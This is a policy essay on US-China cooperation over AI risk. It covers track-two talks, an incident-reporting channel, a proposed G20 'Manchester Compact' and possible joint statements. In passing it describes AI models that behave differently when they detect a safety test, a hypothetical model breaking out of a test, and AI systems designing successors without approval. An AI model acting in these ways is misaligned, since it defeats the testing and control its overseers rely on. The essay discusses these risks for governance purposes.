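In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao proposes a narrower task for experts, starting from the 2024 promise that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. Experts would divide a nuclear decision into steps, identify what AI could do wrong at each one, and discuss which other powerful weapons the promise should cover. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and thinks AI may bring some benefits there.

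This is a good task for track two talks, because scholars can invent a crisis and work through it without revealing how their country's command system operates. But scholars cannot commit their governments to anything. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October that official talks matter because they give Chinese participants a "green light from the top," according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* likewise calls unofficial talks valuable but no substitute for government ones. Soviet experts heard the American case against missile defense for years before their government used it, and Adler's theory that such experts taught governments to cooperate explains only part of what happened next.

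### What should officials discuss?

American experts disagree about whether the new government talks should aim to limit AI. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the talks should not. They want technical officials to meet regularly and exchange methods for testing models and preventing harm. The agenda would cover cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would adopt any precautions without seeking concessions in return, an approach Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action.

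Sheehan gave an example of a useful subject at the same October event. Some AI models may behave differently when they recognize a test, so a model could pass every safety test and still be dangerous in use. A laboratory that learns how to detect this loses little by sharing the method with a rival, because a disaster caused by the rival's model could reach its own country.

Others would go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favors agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the governments could set red lines for AI in cyber operations, biology, military escalation and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this is more than the next phase can achieve, and that red lines might come later, once regular contact has built some trust. James Lewis, who has negotiated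 with China, also opposes treating AI as an arms control issue for now, because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data they would need.

Whether parallel action makes sense depends on the danger. A government that tests its models to make sure they will not help terrorists build a biological weapon protects its own people whatever its rival does. But a pause in automated AI research works only if the other side pauses too, and exchanging test methods neither commits the other side to a pause nor provides a way to check that it has paused.

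Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the current talks as confidence-building measures, a modest category of voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation but have no means of verification or enforcement. Treasury Secretary Bessent's plans fit this description. Before the Shenzhen summit, he said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

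Even a modest exchange can arouse suspicion. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, defended the talks in July as a way to see where China was going with AI. She asked how the United States could otherwise understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to send diplomats to the talks rather than engineers. MacCarthy and Schonander think a similar mismatch spoiled the 2024 meeting in Geneva. Sharing test methods but not test results would reduce the problem, since methods reveal much less than results about a model's weaknesses.

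### Defining an incident

The incident channel may do more than the talks to produce a common idea, because nobody can run it without deciding what counts as an incident. Governments can use a phrase like "strategic stability" for years without defining it, but an official on night duty needs a rule for when to warn the other country.

The choice of concept would affect which events a government reports. One simple rule would cover any event in which AI damages something in the other country, while another would cover any event in which an AI system acts against its operator's instructions.

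| Event | Reportable as damage abroad? | Reportable as loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| An American model breaks out of a test in California and its developer stops it within an hour | No | Yes |
| Criminals use a freely available Chinese model to shut down hospitals in Ohio | Yes | No |
| A government's AI hacking tool spreads beyond its target and damages a foreign power grid | Yes | Yes |
| A thief copies an unreleased model but has not used it | No | No |

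A government that insisted on the damage rule would be treating misuse as the main danger. China would then have to accept that the channel covers crimes committed with its companies' free models. The loss-of-control rule would require reports of near misses, and each report could reveal how capable an unreleased model was. A government that wanted to hear about stolen models would need a third rule. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, found that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite accusations of AI theft. Neither government is likely to report its own hacking tool under any rule.

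The two presidents have not settled such questions. Trump said he and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen but did not go into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent body whose first job would be to agree on shared definitions. The body would also exchange information routinely, set rules for notification and review incidents afterward. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The precedent is mixed, since China canceled a round of the maritime talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker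 of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

Chan suggests starting smaller, with "selective sharing" about incidents that are already public. American and Chinese officials could take 20 known cases and say which ones they would have wanted a warning about. If both sides chose the same 12, they would have the beginnings of a definition without agreeing on any theory. The eight disputed cases would show where their fears differed.

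*Ahead of Beijing*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, a California research group, describes how the institute's researchers adapted a method from intelligence agencies to loss of control over AI and presented it at forums in Shanghai and Beijing. The agencies list in advance the visible signs that an enemy is preparing to attack, then watch for them. If the United States and China shared a list of signs that control over AI was being lost, they could warn each other before any harm occurred. But they would have to agree on what losing control looks like, which is harder than agreeing that it would be bad.

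*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the same institute, calls for "a habit of talking." Experience supports this. Washington and Beijing announced a presidential phone link in April 1998, as War on the Rocks recounts. A year later, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and calls on the hotline went unanswered. The same thing happened after an American and a Chinese military plane collided in 2001, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. A separate line between the two defense ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which is far too slow if an AI system is spreading through a network.

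### The Manchester Compact

Other countries could also supply the words. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain leads the G20 in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
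- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

Washington and Beijing could probably accept the first and last guardrails as they stand, because Xi and Bessent have both endorsed human control and both governments worry about criminals and terrorists. Independent checks would be harder to agree on, because Trump opposes global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026) and China would be wary of foreign experts inside its companies. The G20 works by consensus, so either government could remove whatever it disliked.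 Krasodomski concludes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain needs the support of both.

Britain has a useful precedent, having persuaded the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Each country may also find a British phrase easier to accept than one from its rival. But none of the four guardrails addresses the fear that one country will use AI to dominate another. The compact could give the two governments common terms for discussing accidents and misuse without changing their rivalry.

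### Three statements to test

A short American–Chinese text could go further than the G20 on a few points. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest as a model the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They argue that each government already intended to keep humans in control for its own reasons, so the two had to negotiate only when and where to say so.

One possible statement would extend that promise: *People will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and neither country will act on a warning of attack that comes only from an AI system.* Washington could probably sign it, because it has already promised to keep a human involved in the steps that inform a president's decision, and its forces check satellite warnings against radar. Beijing is less certain to sign, because it did not endorse similar language in Seoul and is still building its warning system. But Lonergan notes that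 the Chinese government wrote in a 2021 paper on military AI that the technology could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and damage strategic stability. The statement addresses that worry without banning AI from warning systems, a ban that Sun thinks neither country would accept.

Another could deal with accidents: *An AI system that nobody controls is a danger to both countries, and each will quickly warn the other if such a system may reach its networks.* Both governments could sign this now. It combines Xi's language about human control with the channel they have already agreed to create, and each government could keep its own name for the technology in its version. They would give up little by signing it, so it would be easy to accept but weak evidence that they share a view of the competition.

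The third would restrain the race itself: *Neither country will let AI systems design more powerful successors unless people approve each step.* Beijing might like a rule that slowed the leading American laboratories, although it would have to apply the rule to its own. Washington would probably refuse a strict version. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both might sign a loose version that let an engineer approve a month of automated research with one click, but it would restrain neither country.

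### Why AI is harder to limit than missiles

The United States could count Soviet missile silos in satellite images, but such images cannot show whether the chips in a data center are running a shopping service or training a dangerous model.

Limits on chips would also weaken over time. Suppose two governments cap each laboratory's computing power just below what a dangerous model requires, and better methods halve that requirement every year. After three years, a laboratory could train the same model with about an eighth of its allowance. The 1972 limit on missile launchers had a similar weakness, since MIRVs let each side add warheads without adding launchers. But each new missile had to be flight-tested where the other side could watch, whereas nobody outside a laboratory can see it try a better training method.

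Private companies hold most of the knowledge, too. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws. It shared the model with organizations that wanted to fix their systems, none of them Chinese, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Anthropic therefore decided, before any diplomat did, what China could learn about a danger to its own networks. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access, which shows that a government can control a model once it knows about it. The Chinese government cannot pass on warnings that its companies have not given it, and only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia cited in a column in Jewish World Review.

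AI also has great civilian value, unlike ICBMs. Chinese companies release most of their models for anyone to download, and the Trump administration has encouraged American companies to do the same. Limiting these releases might keep dangerous tools from criminals, but it would hurt businesses and researchers in both countries.

The deepest difference between the nuclear and AI cases is what each side needs to feel safe. Two countries can both have enough surviving missiles to retaliate, but they cannot both lead in AI. Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). China's five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. If security really depends on leading, no arrangement can satisfy both governments.

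The lead may matter less than the two governments think if it keeps disappearing. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models scored about 3 percent below their American rivals on standard tests, compared with 15 percent earlier in the year. Such figures can mislead. If one model answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly and another answers 92, the scores differ by about 3 percent, but the weaker model makes 60 percent more mistakes. The tests also exclude unreleased models. A better hope is that the two governments share some goals that do not depend on being ahead. Both can have secure networks, reliable control of their own models and protection from terrorists at the same time.

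### Limits without a common doctrine

Governments may not need a shared concept, since the ABM Treaty rested largely on matching interests. If so, American and Chinese officials should spend less time on principles and look for a trade.

The obvious trade would exchange American chips for Chinese limits on freely released models. Each government would give up something the other considers dangerous. MacCarthy and Schonander reject that trade and want chip controls kept out of the safety talks, as does McGuire. Their caution has a practical basis, since neither side could undo the trade. A country that left the ABM Treaty could start building interceptors again, but Washington could not recall chips it had already sold, and Beijing could not recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

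A crisis could change these interests quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) therefore recommends that governments prepare draft treaties and red lines now, to use if an AI disaster makes agreement possible. The history of unanswered calls is a reason to doubt that a disaster would lead to agreement, because each country may blame the other and stop talking.

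Even a bargain based only on interests needs some common definitions. The negotiators of the ABM Treaty had to define an ABM system before they could limit one, and they did so without agreeing on why such systems were dangerous. American and Chinese officials could define a reportable incident or an automated research project in the same way.
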